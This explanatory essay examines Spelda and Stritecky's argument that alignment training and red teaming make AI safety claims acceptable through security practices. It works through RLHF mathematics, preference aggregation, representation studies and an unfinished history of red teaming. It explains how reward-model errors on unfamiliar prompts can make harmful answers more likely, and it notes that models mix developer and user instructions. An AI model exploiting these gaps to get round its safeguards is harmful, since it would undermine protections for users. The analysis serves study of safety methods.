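# Securitisation of AI safety: how alignment training and red teaming make safety claims acceptable

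## What securitisation means and how it is applied to AI safety

Securitisation is a term from security studies, a branch of international relations. It means the process by which people come to treat an issue as a danger that somebody must hold off, and that justifies the means of doing so. Researchers have mostly used the idea to study migration, terrorism, disease and environmental damage. In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) applied it to the companies that build large language models. They asked what makes these companies' statements about safety trustworthy, and concluded that the routines of safety work did more to make the statements acceptable than the methods' actual capabilities did. They studied what companies do in the name of safety, not how governments treat AI as an issue of national security.

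A general-purpose model is an AI model that can take on many tasks its developer did not list in advance, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Developers first train such a model on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, and at that stage it will imitate harmful material as readily as anything else. Alignment training then adjusts the model so that its answers fit preferences people have stated or rules the developer has written. In red teaming, people or other models try to make the system behave harmfully, and the developer trains it again on the failures they find. A safety claim is a developer's public statement that the model is safe enough to release or use. A safety guarantee would be much stronger, since it would have to hold for every input in a stated range, including those nobody tried. Spelda and Stritecky's argument is about the gap between safety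 claims and safety guarantees.

### Declarations: the Copenhagen School

In the 1990s a group of scholars who became known as the Copenhagen School proposed studying security problems by looking at the people who name a threat rather than at the threat itself. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, a 1995 chapter, Wæver treated "security" as a speech act, an utterance that does something by being uttered, as a promise does. When a representative of the state calls some development a security matter, the speaker "claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it". Wæver set aside the separate question of whether the development really endangers anyone.

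Wæver's clearest case was Eastern Europe during the Cold War. The communist regimes there tied public order to the survival of the system, so they could treat almost any contact with Western society as a threat, and they recognised no limit on how they might respond to a threat. Western politicians who wanted change had to keep their demands small enough to avoid setting off this response. In 1989, declaring a threat to security stopped working. The elites had lost confidence in their own story, and nobody wanted to be the one to call for order. Wæver thought the possibility that a speech act could fail in this way was part of what gave it meaning.

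Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998), in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, turned the idea into a general method for distinguishing securitisation from politicisation. They still tied security to survival, but accepted that people can present almost anything as a question of survival. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) lists the five sectors they examined: military, environmental, economic, societal and political. In each sector, a securitising actor presents something as a threat to the existence of something valued, called the referent object. If an audience accepts this, measures that the normal rules would have forbidden become legitimate. A later definition by Buzan and Wæver, which Stritzel (2007) quotes, sets a lower bar for success, requiring only that the shared understanding enables a call for exceptional measures.

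Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde held that "the issue is securitized only if and when the audience accepts it as such", yet they gave little guidance on who the audience is or how a researcher would recognise acceptance. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of two decades of this literature, count the audience among its least developed concepts. They report some attempts to develop it. One separates an audience's moral support from the formal mandate it can give. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Tony Blair won a formal mandate from Parliament but failed to win the moral support of the British public. Another distinguishes popular, elite, technocratic and scientific settings, each with its own expectations about what makes an argument convincing. These distinctions matter for AI because a company's safety claim reaches regulators, customers, investors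 and the public more or less at once, and a test report that satisfies a purchasing department may not persuade a parliament.

Wæver also argued that security and insecurity are not opposites, because both involve a security problem. Insecurity means there is no response to the problem, while security means there is some response. People who face no danger don't describe themselves as secure. A developer that announces its model has passed extensive safety testing therefore also implies that the model needed it.

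Part of the Copenhagen account applies easily to AI, since companies publicly declare grave risks and need certain audiences' acceptance. Its third part, exceptional measures, fits AI poorly. No company that Spelda and Stritecky describe asks for an emergency power or the suspension of a rule. The companies want to keep developing and selling their products, so a researcher who looks only for exceptional measures will find nothing to study.

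### Routines: the Paris School

A second group of scholars, around the French political scientist Didier Bigo, had already made emergency less central to the idea of security. In *Security Practices*, an essay co-written with Bigo, Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues (2010) agree with Wæver that security is the product of a social process. But they object that the Copenhagen School focuses too much on what leaders say and neglects the technical, material and historical conditions that let those words have any effect. In their view, much of security is everyday work, such as officers checking documents, analysts filling in records and lawyers drafting the rules for access to those records. They call this work "practice", meaning routine behaviour that ties together bodies, equipment, know-how and background assumptions.

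The paper quotes the political scientist Vincent Pouliot, who writes that "a practice can be oriented toward a goal without being consciously informed by it." One can therefore describe safety work at AI companies as securitisation without accusing the people who do it of bad faith. A red teamer may care only about finding dangerous behaviour, and her work may still help to sell the model.

Bigo and his co-authors write "(in)securitisation", with brackets, to show that the same routines define both protection and danger. For example, a check that protects one group of travellers also marks out another group as the people to be checked. They go further and claim that any attempt to obtain maximum security always provokes maximum insecurity, but they support this only by citing earlier work by Bigo and offer no measurements. The weaker claim, that a protective routine also defines what to fear,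 is easier to defend and is all that the application to AI requires.

The people who run these routines form what Bigo calls a field of (in)security professionals. He takes the term "field" from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who uses it to mean a social space in which people compete for the same stakes with unequal resources, such as money, rank, expertise and reputation. In Bigo's studies of Europe, the field includes police officers, soldiers, customs officials, intelligence analysts and private contractors. They argue over budgets and jurisdiction but share a picture of the threat, and their authority rests on the claim to know more about it than outsiders do. In their 2016 review, Balzacq and colleagues note that such fields often include academics, whose mere presence tends to lend scientific standing to the knowledge the field produces. Fields also expand. When the same agencies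 deal with terrorism, drug trafficking, migration and asylum, the four start to look like one problem, and asylum seekers face an apparatus designed with criminals in mind.

In this account, exceptional measures are no longer a test of securitisation. The 2010 essay gives the example of the waiting zones at French airports, where a person can stand on French soil without having legally entered France, and therefore has fewer rights than someone a few metres away. France created the zones through ordinary legislation, without declaring an emergency.

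### An example: the EU's police and migration databases

The Paris School's favourite example is the databases that European Union states share for policing and border control. They include the Schengen Information System, which holds alerts about people and objects that the authorities are looking for, the Visa Information System, and Eurodac, which stores the fingerprints of asylum seekers. These systems operate without a minister having to declare that migrants threaten Europe. Throughout the day, officers take fingerprints, check whether the system returns a match, and act on the result.

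Over time, officials have pushed to connect the systems. Trauttmansdorff (2025), in *Against interoperability*, defines this interoperability as the capacity to process travellers' data across multiple databases. A record that began as a visa application can then serve a criminal inquiry. According to Valsamis Mitsilegas, a scholar of EU law, this change blurs the rule that authorities may use personal data only for the purpose for which they collected it, and it largely escapes political argument because officials present it as a technical matter.

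The change also affects who decides where security ends and insecurity begins. Bigo (2020), in *The socio-genesis of a guild of 'digital technologies' justifying transnational interoperable databases*, argues that data analysts and engineers of IT systems now make that decision in practice. *Governing Border Security Infrastructures*, a post from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, extends the point to the technicians who maintain the systems. Their work sustains the control of people on the move, and it is so mundane that hardly anyone questions it. According to the 2016 review, Thierry Balzacq's research on the databases led him to conclude that the exchange of information had itself created a field of insecurity, and that interoperability had turned some officials into security professionals.

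Balzacq wanted a vocabulary for equipment of this kind. He defined a security tool as "an identifiable social and technical ‘dispositif’ embodying a specific threat image", through which authorities shape public action on a security issue. *Dispositif* is Michel Foucault's word for a whole arrangement of talk, institutions, laws, buildings and administrative measures that hang together. A database in this sense includes the clerks, the access rules and the retention periods as well as the servers. The 2010 essay draws four characteristics out of the definition:

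1. **Defining features and design traits.** Defining features align a tool with others of its kind, and design traits set it apart. All the EU databases collect, store and exchange information. They differ in what they collect, how long they keep it and who may retrieve it.
2. **The actions it configures.** Each tool brings its own procedures, skill requirements and delivery mechanisms, and so settles who takes part in the work and in what role.
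3. **The public action it reshapes.** Once a tool is in place, what public authorities do about the problem changes to fit it.
4. **The image of the threat it carries.** A tool contains a picture of the danger and, with it, much of the answer about what to do. The databases sort the people who enter and move within the EU into categories, and they favour one style of policing, which is to trace and locate the people on file.

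A tool doesn't have to work well to have the four characteristics on this list. Even a database full of errors would have them all. Balzacq and colleagues are sceptical that technology improves security, and they insist that technical merit alone never explains why authorities choose a tool or what follows from the choice. Because the framework doesn't depend on how well a tool performs, it appeals to somebody who wants to explain the success of methods that, in his view, can't deliver what people expect of them.

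### Spelda and Stritecky's argument

That is the use to which Spelda and Stritecky put it. Their article is a conceptual analysis of published work. They bring together computer science papers on the limits of alignment training and red teaming, public statements by Anthropic and OpenAI, and the theory of the Paris School, and they state that they generated no new data. They interviewed no officials, surveyed no customers and did not trace how any regulation came to be drafted. The argument runs through the whole article and they don't number its steps, but it comes to this:

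1. Companies that develop general-purpose models claim that the models are safe, and policymakers ask for guarantees of safety.
2. Alignment training adapts a model to people's preferences. It could support a guarantee only if it removed every unsafe capability that the model picked up earlier, and no developer can ensure that it does.
3. Red teaming tries a sample of inputs. Good behaviour on the sample supports a prediction about other inputs, but it can't verify that the prediction is true.
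4. Repeating the two in turn doesn't solve the problem, since attackers can still find inputs that break the training, and users who are able to train a model further can undo it.
5. So there is a gap between what the methods can do and the guarantees that policymakers want and companies appear to offer.
6. Public authorities have nevertheless accepted alignment training and red teaming as sufficient for AI safety.
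7. The capabilities of the methods can't account for this acceptance. The security practices that companies carry out with the methods can.

The conclusion is that safety claims about general-purpose models are part of a process of securitisation, which supports the commercial development of systems whose trustworthiness developers can test only imperfectly and cannot guarantee.

Steps 2 to 4 are technical claims, each supported by a body of experiments and some formal results, and one can accept them without knowing the Copenhagen or Paris schools of securitisation theory. Step 6 is a political claim. Its main evidence is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which gave red teaming a prominent place and which President Trump's administration rescinded on 20 January 2025. Giving a test a prominent place does not amount to accepting it as sufficient, so the order supports a weaker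 claim than the one Spelda and Stritecky make.

Step 7 is the most important step in the argument and has the least support. It reasons from the claim that the methods don't justify the acceptance to the conclusion that something else produced it, and offers the practices as the likely cause. Spelda and Stritecky also mention a competing explanation, that red teaming entered the order through a successful partnership between government and industry. They describe their preferred reading as one taken "from a critical perspective" and offer no evidence that would decide between the two. Step 7 could still be right, but it is best read as a hypothesis about how acceptance came about. It fits the facts they cite, and other accounts might fit them too.

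Spelda and Stritecky write that the most visible part of securitisation consists of speech acts in which companies announce that they are preparing responsibly for more capable systems. They cite Anthropic's statement of its core views on AI safety, its Responsible Scaling Policy, and several OpenAI publications, all from 2023. In these announcements, the company tacitly admits that present methods fall short and says that a broad research programme will address the problem. Spelda and Stritecky argue that nobody can make sense of such announcements without considering the companies' daily work of alignment and red teaming. A promise to handle the risks of the next model sounds credible from a company that already employs people to align and red-team the current one.

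### The four characteristics applied to AI

Spelda and Stritecky then apply Balzacq's list to daily AI safety work. For alignment training, they concentrate on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's alternative answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the rankings, and its scores guide the training of the first. They say that human preferences are the defining feature of this tool and that the reward model is its design trait. The distinction is clearer when the method is compared with Direct Preference Optimization, which also learns from preferences over answers but trains no separate reward model. Classifying the parts this way draws attention to whose preferences are used, a question that engineers may overlook.

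Red teaming is the second element, the actions that a tool configures. Red teamers look for gaps left by alignment training, so the preferences and rules that a developer trained into the model also shape what they test. Under Balzacq's three headings, the requirements concern who does the testing, the procedures concern how they probe the model, and the delivery mechanisms concern what the company reports afterwards and to whom. Spelda and Stritecky find fault under all three, mostly because the testers represent too narrow a range of people and because no common standard governs the reports.

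They treat the last two characteristics together, as the end point of the process. The public action is AI governance, meaning the laws, orders and commitments through which governments respond to AI. The image is of safe and socially responsible innovation, in line with public policy. They write that the practice "reconfigured the image of AI safety" and so prepared the ground for public action based on the assumption that the methods were good enough.

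The mapping is inexact here, because Balzacq's fourth characteristic is an image of a threat and Spelda and Stritecky replace it with an image of safety. One can still infer a threat image from the two methods, since both treat danger as a bad answer to a prompt, which a tester can find and further training can remove. That image suits the people who build models because it turns the danger into a list of product defects, which engineers know how to shorten. But it leaves out harms that don't show up in any single answer. Spelda and Stritecky come close to saying this when they cite Rauh and colleagues, who warn that tests centred on the model can obscure harms arising in the wider social setting.

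AI safety also differs from the European databases in two ways. First, a police database exists for security, and nobody sells it to the travellers whose fingerprints it holds. Alignment training turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, so it would be worth paying for even if no regulator had asked about safety. Spelda and Stritecky describe the methods as good for developing products but bad for developing products with safety guarantees, and say the securitisation process ended by "certifying" product development as a safe practice. Second, border agencies claim to protect the public from people who come from elsewhere, whereas an AI company offers protection from something it made itself and, in most cases, knows more about than any of its audiences do.

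## Alignment training: how it works and whose preferences it uses

Alignment training relies on comparisons because most people can say which of two replies they prefer, while nobody can write a formula for a helpful or harmless one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback turns these choices into numbers that a training algorithm can use. Researchers developed the method for simulated robots and Atari games and later applied it to summarising text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, a raw text predictor, into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. Developers have since changed much of the procedure, but the later methods are easiest to understand as changes to this one.

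### The four steps of InstructGPT

About 40 contractors, whom OpenAI hired through Upwork and Scale AI, supplied the human judgement. Ouyang and colleagues count three steps. Spelda and Stritecky count four, because they separate writing the model answers from training on them:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, some of which came from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors themselves.
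2. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, a stage that engineers call supervised fine-tuning.
3. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine alternative answers from best to worst. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict their choices.
4. The fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the model so that it would earn higher scores.

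In the fourth step, the reward model scores the answers in place of the contractors. No person reads them, so any errors in the reward model's predictions of the contractors' preferences carry over into the training.

The method worked very well by OpenAI's own standard. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85 ± 3 per cent of the time. They even preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The final training run for the largest model used less than 2 per cent of the computing needed to train GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the source text, InstructGPT made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21 per cent against 41 per cent).

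The results on harm were weaker. InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text, but it did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias. When a prompt asked for the most biased output possible, InstructGPT's text was more toxic than that of a GPT-3 model of the same size, because it followed instructions better. These results are consistent with what OpenAI told its contractors, which was to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness during training. OpenAI reversed that order only for the final evaluation. It had also asked the contractors at first to judge whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much guesswork about how people would use the answer.

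### How preferences change the probabilities

The reward model needs a way to get from rankings to scores. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as follows. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

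Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of winning. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73 per cent, and a five-point lead raises it to 99.3 per cent. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the contractors' choices most probable. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

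The fourth step then looks for a model that earns high scores without moving too far from where it started. Write π for the model under training, seen as a set of probabilities over possible answers, and π_ref for the model as it stood after the second step. The aim is to

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and β sets how heavily each unit of difference is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on answers typical of the starting model, and its scores become unreliable on very different text. Without the penalty, the model might also end up repeating a single high-scoring answer.

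This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing by the total over all answers, which Rafailov and colleagues write as Z(x), makes the probabilities add up to one. One can check the solution by substituting it back. For any given prompt, the quantity to maximise equals β · log Z(x) minus β times the divergence between π and the distribution in the formula. The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best choice of π is the distribution in the formula.

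In the formula, training multiplies the starting model's probability of giving each answer by an exponential factor that depends on the answer's score. The exponential of any finite number is greater than zero, so an answer that had some probability before training still has some afterwards, however bad its score. This applies to every possible harmful answer, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to every string of words. Developers can rule out some answers by making the model skip its least likely words when it generates text, but this method excludes words because they are unlikely, whether or not they are harmful.

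Suppose, for example, that harmful answers make up 2 per cent of the starting model's replies to a prompt, that the reward model scores them 5 points below the harmless ones, and that β is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by exp(−5/0.5), or about 0.000045. The probability falls from 2 per cent to about 9 in 10 million, a reduction of more than 20,000 times.

Now suppose the prompt is unfamiliar, perhaps because it phrases the request in a way no contractor saw, and the reward model wrongly scores the harmful answers 1 point higher than the harmless ones. Training multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4, which raises its probability from 2 per cent to about 13 per cent. The procedure has worked as designed, given the scores it had, but the model is now more dangerous on this prompt than before.

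Lowering β doesn't solve this. If β is 0.25, correctly scored harmful answers fall to about 4 in 100 billion, but wrongly scored ones rise to about 53 per cent, because training harder against the reward model amplifies the effect of its errors as well as its correct scores.

These figures describe the ideal solution. Real training only approximates it, by adjusting billions of parameters in small steps on a limited set of prompts, so the true probabilities could be higher or lower. But Wolf (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proving within a formal framework that if alignment training makes a behaviour rarer without removing it, some prompt can still trigger it.

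### Newer methods and the limits they remove

By 2025 developers had several methods for replacing or extending parts of this procedure, and they often combine these methods. Each removes a limitation, but training still does not guarantee that a model is safe.

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. They rearranged the exact solution so that an answer's score equals β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has raised its probability, plus a term that is the same for all answers to that prompt. Comparing two answers cancels this term, so developers can train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, raising the probability of the first relative to the second. This is simpler and more stable. It also avoids a problem noted in *Foundations of Large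 Language Models* (2025), that a badly trained reward model can greatly affect what the main model learns. However, the new method aims at the same solution as the old one, so harmful answers keep some probability. The scores are still implicit in the model's own probabilities, and they can still be wrong on unfamiliar prompts.

Human rankings are slow and expensive, so developers often use an existing AI model to pick the better of two answers. Spelda and Stritecky accept that this allowed development to scale up, and warn that it reduces participation. The preferences still come from whoever shaped the judging model, but it is harder to tell who that was.

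Written constitutions make the preferences easier to inspect. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, the developer writes down principles and trains the model to follow them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a list of principles much more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers. That seems right, but a constitution shows what the developer wanted, which may differ from what the model does. *C3AI* (2025) reports that no earlier study had investigated how well a model trained this way follows any specific principle in its constitution. OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. Using one document for all three keeps them consistent, but training and evaluation could then both miss a harm that the document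 leaves out.

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer can be trained to reason over a safety policy. Spelda and Stritecky describe one such method, Deliberative Alignment, which Guan and colleagues published in 2024. It trains the model to draw on the part of the policy relevant to the user's request as it reasons. The model can work from the rule's text instead of having to infer the rule from thousands of examples, as in the older method, which ought to help with requests that resemble none of the examples. But a reward model with access to the policy still selects the training examples and scores the answers in the final stage, so scoring errors remain possible.

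Where a program can check answers, as in much of mathematics, developers can drop the reward model and reward correct answers directly, a variant Spelda and Stritecky also mention. This removes the reward model's scoring errors in those fields, but no comparable program exists for checking whether advice is harmful.

### Why the method is adaptation and not a guarantee

Spelda and Stritecky call reinforcement learning from human feedback a "domain adaptation" method rather than a guarantee, because no developer can ensure that it removes every unsafe capability. They give three reasons, and the InstructGPT data help show how strong each one is.

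People give incomplete, biased or confused feedback, whether by accident, out of malice or because the comparison is hard. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, even though OpenAI had selected them partly for agreeing with its own researchers. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label each comparison in most cases, so it usually couldn't tell a considered minority view from a mistake.

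The reward model may also generalise wrongly from good feedback. OpenAI tested this by splitting its contractors into five groups, training reward models on the choices of four groups and predicting those of the fifth. The models were right 69.6 per cent of the time, against 72.4 per cent for contractors whose choices they had trained on. The contractors predicted each other's choices about 72 per cent of the time, so the reward model generalised well to new people from the same pool. The test provides much weaker evidence about new kinds of prompt, which is where the reward model failed in the example above.

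Finally, nobody can collect preferences about every harmful thing a general-purpose model might be able to do. This is the strongest of the three reasons because better contractors and larger reward models wouldn't solve this problem.

The methods above can't support a safety guarantee even if it covers only a model's behaviour and not its capabilities. A customer may accept this weaker guarantee, not caring whether a model could explain how to make a poison so long as it never does. Suppose a developer promised only that harmful answers would stay below one in a million for every prompt of a certain kind. In the example, the rate of harmful answers is barely below that limit where the reward model is right, but exceeds it by a factor of more than 100,000 where the reward model is wrong. To make the promise honestly, the developer would need a limit on the reward model's error for every prompt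 of that kind, and none of these methods provides one.

So Spelda and Stritecky are right that alignment training alone can't support a guarantee, but it can still do a great deal of good. A procedure that makes harmful answers 20,000 times rarer on most prompts is worth having, and testers try to measure how often the exceptions occur.

### Whose preferences

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to the preferences of a specific group of people, and they declined to call the result alignment with human values. The contractors supplied the answers and rankings. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a chat room. Customers supplied most of the prompts, and OpenAI had picked these customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

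Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Roughly three quarters were under 35 and none was 65 or older. The largest national groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis, at 22 per cent each, followed by Americans at 17 per cent. OpenAI checked whether its results depended on the contractors who had supplied the training data. It hired a second group who had supplied none and hadn't gone through the screening, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. But they came from the same vendors, so the check is weak evidence about people whom such vendors rarely reach.

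In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups. None of the models represented the public well, and even the least typical of the 60 groups was closer to the general population than any model was.

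Several of the newer models, which had been trained with human feedback, scored worse than the raw ones. OpenAI's raw model davinci scored 0.801 for people with incomes under $30,000 and 0.777 for people with incomes over $100,000. The later text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained on feedback, scored 0.692 and 0.708, so it matched both groups less well and now matched the richer group better than the poorer one. It also tended to put more than 99 per cent of its probability on a single answer, so it expressed near-unanimous approval of Joe Biden when even Democrats were divided.

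The groups the model matched best resembled OpenAI's published contractor demographics, but Santurkar and colleagues caution against inferring that the contractors' opinions had passed into the model, because the data behind OpenAI's production models aren't public. Their results give two more reasons for caution. AI21's feedback-tuned model hardly differed from its raw counterpart (0.813 against 0.825 for the lower income group, 0.790 against 0.794 for the higher), so such training doesn't inevitably cause the shift. And all nine models, including the raw ones, represented people over 65 poorly, so a lack of elderly contractors can't be the whole explanation.

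Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, could separate the stages of training more clearly because they used open models whose developers had mostly released the intermediate versions. They studied nine models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. In one test, a model read the transcript of a word-guessing game played in American, Indian or Nigerian English and had to name the secret word. Before alignment training, the models did badly on all three, with scores about 1 percentage point apart. Afterwards they did better on all three, but American English led by as much as 17.1 points. In one Mistral model, training to imitate written answers raised accuracy by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian and 15.2 for Indian. Most of the disparity arose at this stage, and the later training on preferences changed little.

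The same study compared the models' answers with opinion surveys from seven countries. Llama 2 began 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion, but its chat version ended 3.5 points closer to American opinion. The models also moved towards the United States relative to Jordan and China, but not relative to Germany or Australia. But reading comprehension improved in most of the nine languages tested, apparently because one supposedly English training set was 13 per cent non-English.

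Spelda and Stritecky cite Ryan and colleagues as evidence that unrepresentative human preferences lead to reward models that marginalise already underrepresented communities. The study supports a more limited claim. Ryan and colleagues had one reward model, Starling, score answers that named different countries in reply to 554 questions from Reddit. Starling's ranking of countries closely matched that of US citizens in a Gallup poll (a correlation of 0.85 with the 2023 results). But its developers had trained it on feedback from GPT-4, with no human raters directly involved, and its ranking barely appeared in the language model they then trained with it. For questions far from the training prompts, that model kept its preferences from pretraining. The general worry about representation remains, but this evidence suggests that the written examples and the pretraining data are more responsible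 than the reward model.

The scores show that alignment training can shift a model towards some groups without anyone deciding that it should. They don't describe today's chatbots, because developers have long since replaced all of these models.

### Combining conflicting preferences

Recruiting a more representative group wouldn't settle whose preferences win, because its members would disagree. The standard method resolves disagreement in a way few people would choose deliberately. Suppose 60 out of 100 people want a model to decline a request, 40 want it to answer, and the starting model is equally likely to do either. The Bradley–Terry model turns this split into a score difference of about 0.4. If β is 1, the trained model declines 60 per cent of the time, which matches the group. If β is 0.5, it declines 69 per cent of the time, and if β is 0.1, 98 per cent of the time. The choice of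 β therefore determines whether a large minority keeps its influence or loses almost all of it. This may partly explain why text-davinci-003 reduced divided opinions to a single answer, although Santurkar and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

Sometimes no set of scores fits the group's preferences. For example, the group might split into three equal parts. The first ranks the answers A, B, C from best to worst, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two thirds of the group then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so the best available fit gives all three answers the same score. The reward model then treats the answers as equally good, although nobody in the group thinks they are.

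Other rules for combining conflicting rankings are possible, but every rule favours somebody. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text mainly affects a minority, it may be right to give more weight to contractors from that minority. Both this and counting everyone equally are reasonable moral positions, and preference data cannot establish either. Spelda and Stritecky complain that, apart from reports on a few experiments, companies have not explained how they combine conflicting rankings for their commercial models.

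### Asking the public

Anthropic published one such experiment in October 2023, carried out with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. According to *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the organisers recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, after screening out people who had never heard of generative AI. The participants proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on them. The organisers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and rules that training couldn't implement, which left 275 rules.

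To choose among these, the team sorted participants by their voting patterns into two opinion groups, one almost twice as large as the other. They scored each rule by multiplying the estimated share of the first group that agreed with it by the estimated share of the second. They kept the highest-scoring rules until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution, which put the cut-off score at about 0.72.

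*Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls this a kind of majority rule, but multiplying the groups' levels of support can exclude a rule that is more popular overall than one that is included. Suppose one group is twice the size of the other. A rule supported by everyone in the larger group and 65 per cent of the smaller has 88 per cent support overall, but it scores 0.65 and is left out. A rule with 86 per cent support in both groups scores 0.74 and is included. Huang and colleagues chose this method to protect the smaller group from the larger. It also keeps divisive rules out of the constitution, so the model gets no guidance from the public on the matters that divide people most.

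Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The first showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well in tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing. So public input needn't make a model less capable. It is less certain whether the model follows the public's rules, because they could not measure this directly.

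OpenAI took a different approach in *Collective alignment* (2025), asking about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. About a third of them lived in the United States, and all could read English. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and found that people agreed with these rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

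The 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret because, as OpenAI acknowledges, some of the agreement may come from the human preference data used to train the model that applied the Spec. OpenAI also concentrated on preferences that participants shared, and said it would study their disagreements in future. It consulted the participants but gave them no say in the decisions. It turned their rankings into proposed changes without asking them whether the proposals reflected what they meant, then adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest after an internal review.

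OpenAI names greater legitimacy as a key goal of the work, and public input is better suited to providing legitimacy than to guaranteeing safety. Spelda and Stritecky tend to merge the two, writing that without participation and diversity it is difficult to speak of safety guarantees from alignment. Even with a perfectly representative panel, the model could still give harmful answers, and the reward model could wrongly score answers to unfamiliar prompts. Representation does affect safety in a narrower way. If nobody who ranks the answers recognises a regional slur, or knows that a certain home remedy is poisonous, the rankings will not train the reward model to score such answers lower, and training may make them more common.

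## Red teaming: how it works and who does it

Developers use red teaming to look for prompts where alignment training has failed, ideally before customers find them. The term comes from the military, and its meaning changed each time a new profession adopted it.

### From war games to prompts

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) dates the term to the 1960s at the latest, when the US military modelled Soviet behaviour using a red team for the Soviet side and a blue team for the American. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research institute Data & Society, traces the idea further back, to the devil's advocates of the Roman Catholic Church. A military red team exists to make an organisation doubt its own plan, and it succeeds when it exposes a mistaken assumption. It may argue for a rival reading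 of the evidence, or assume that an operation has already failed and work out why.

Computer security specialists kept the red and blue team names but turned the thought experiment into a real intrusion that the target's owner agrees to. The red team tries to get into a building or network and the blue team tries to keep it out, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Specialists distinguish this from penetration testing, which measures how far an attacker could exploit the weaknesses of a particular target. A red team also examines the staff and their procedures. One specialist told Singh and colleagues that his job had been to tell organisations they needed a risk assessment.

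In the 1980s governments and the press treated hackers as criminals. But in 1998 the US Senate invited the hacker group L0pht to testify about weak security, and by the early 2010s Google and Facebook were paying strangers to report flaws. Social media companies relied on users to flag harmful posts and on low-paid contractors in poorer countries to review them. Singh and colleagues see the testing of language models as a descendant of both practices, which helps explain why people with such different skills now do it.

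Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018 and expanded its work from security weaknesses to include offensive and false output. Three other companies published red-teaming work in 2022. Google DeepMind had a language model write the test prompts, OpenAI brought in experts to test its image generator DALL·E 2, and Anthropic paid crowdworkers to do the testing. In each case, the tester gives the system a prompt and a person or program judges the output. Anyone who can write a sentence can attack a language model without breaking into a computer system, because the model receives the developer's instructions and the user's text through the same channel and doesn't reliably distinguish between them.

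When red teaming moved from networks to chatbots, its aim also changed, from helping to protect the system from attackers to mostly trying to protect people from the system. CSET objected in 2023 that the new meaning of the term leaves out dangers such as theft of the model, and that prompting a chatbot resembles ordinary stress testing of software. The specialist who recommended risk assessments complained more harshly that much of the work consists of routine checks a company should have finished earlier. Singh and colleagues would rather keep the meaning open while people experiment.

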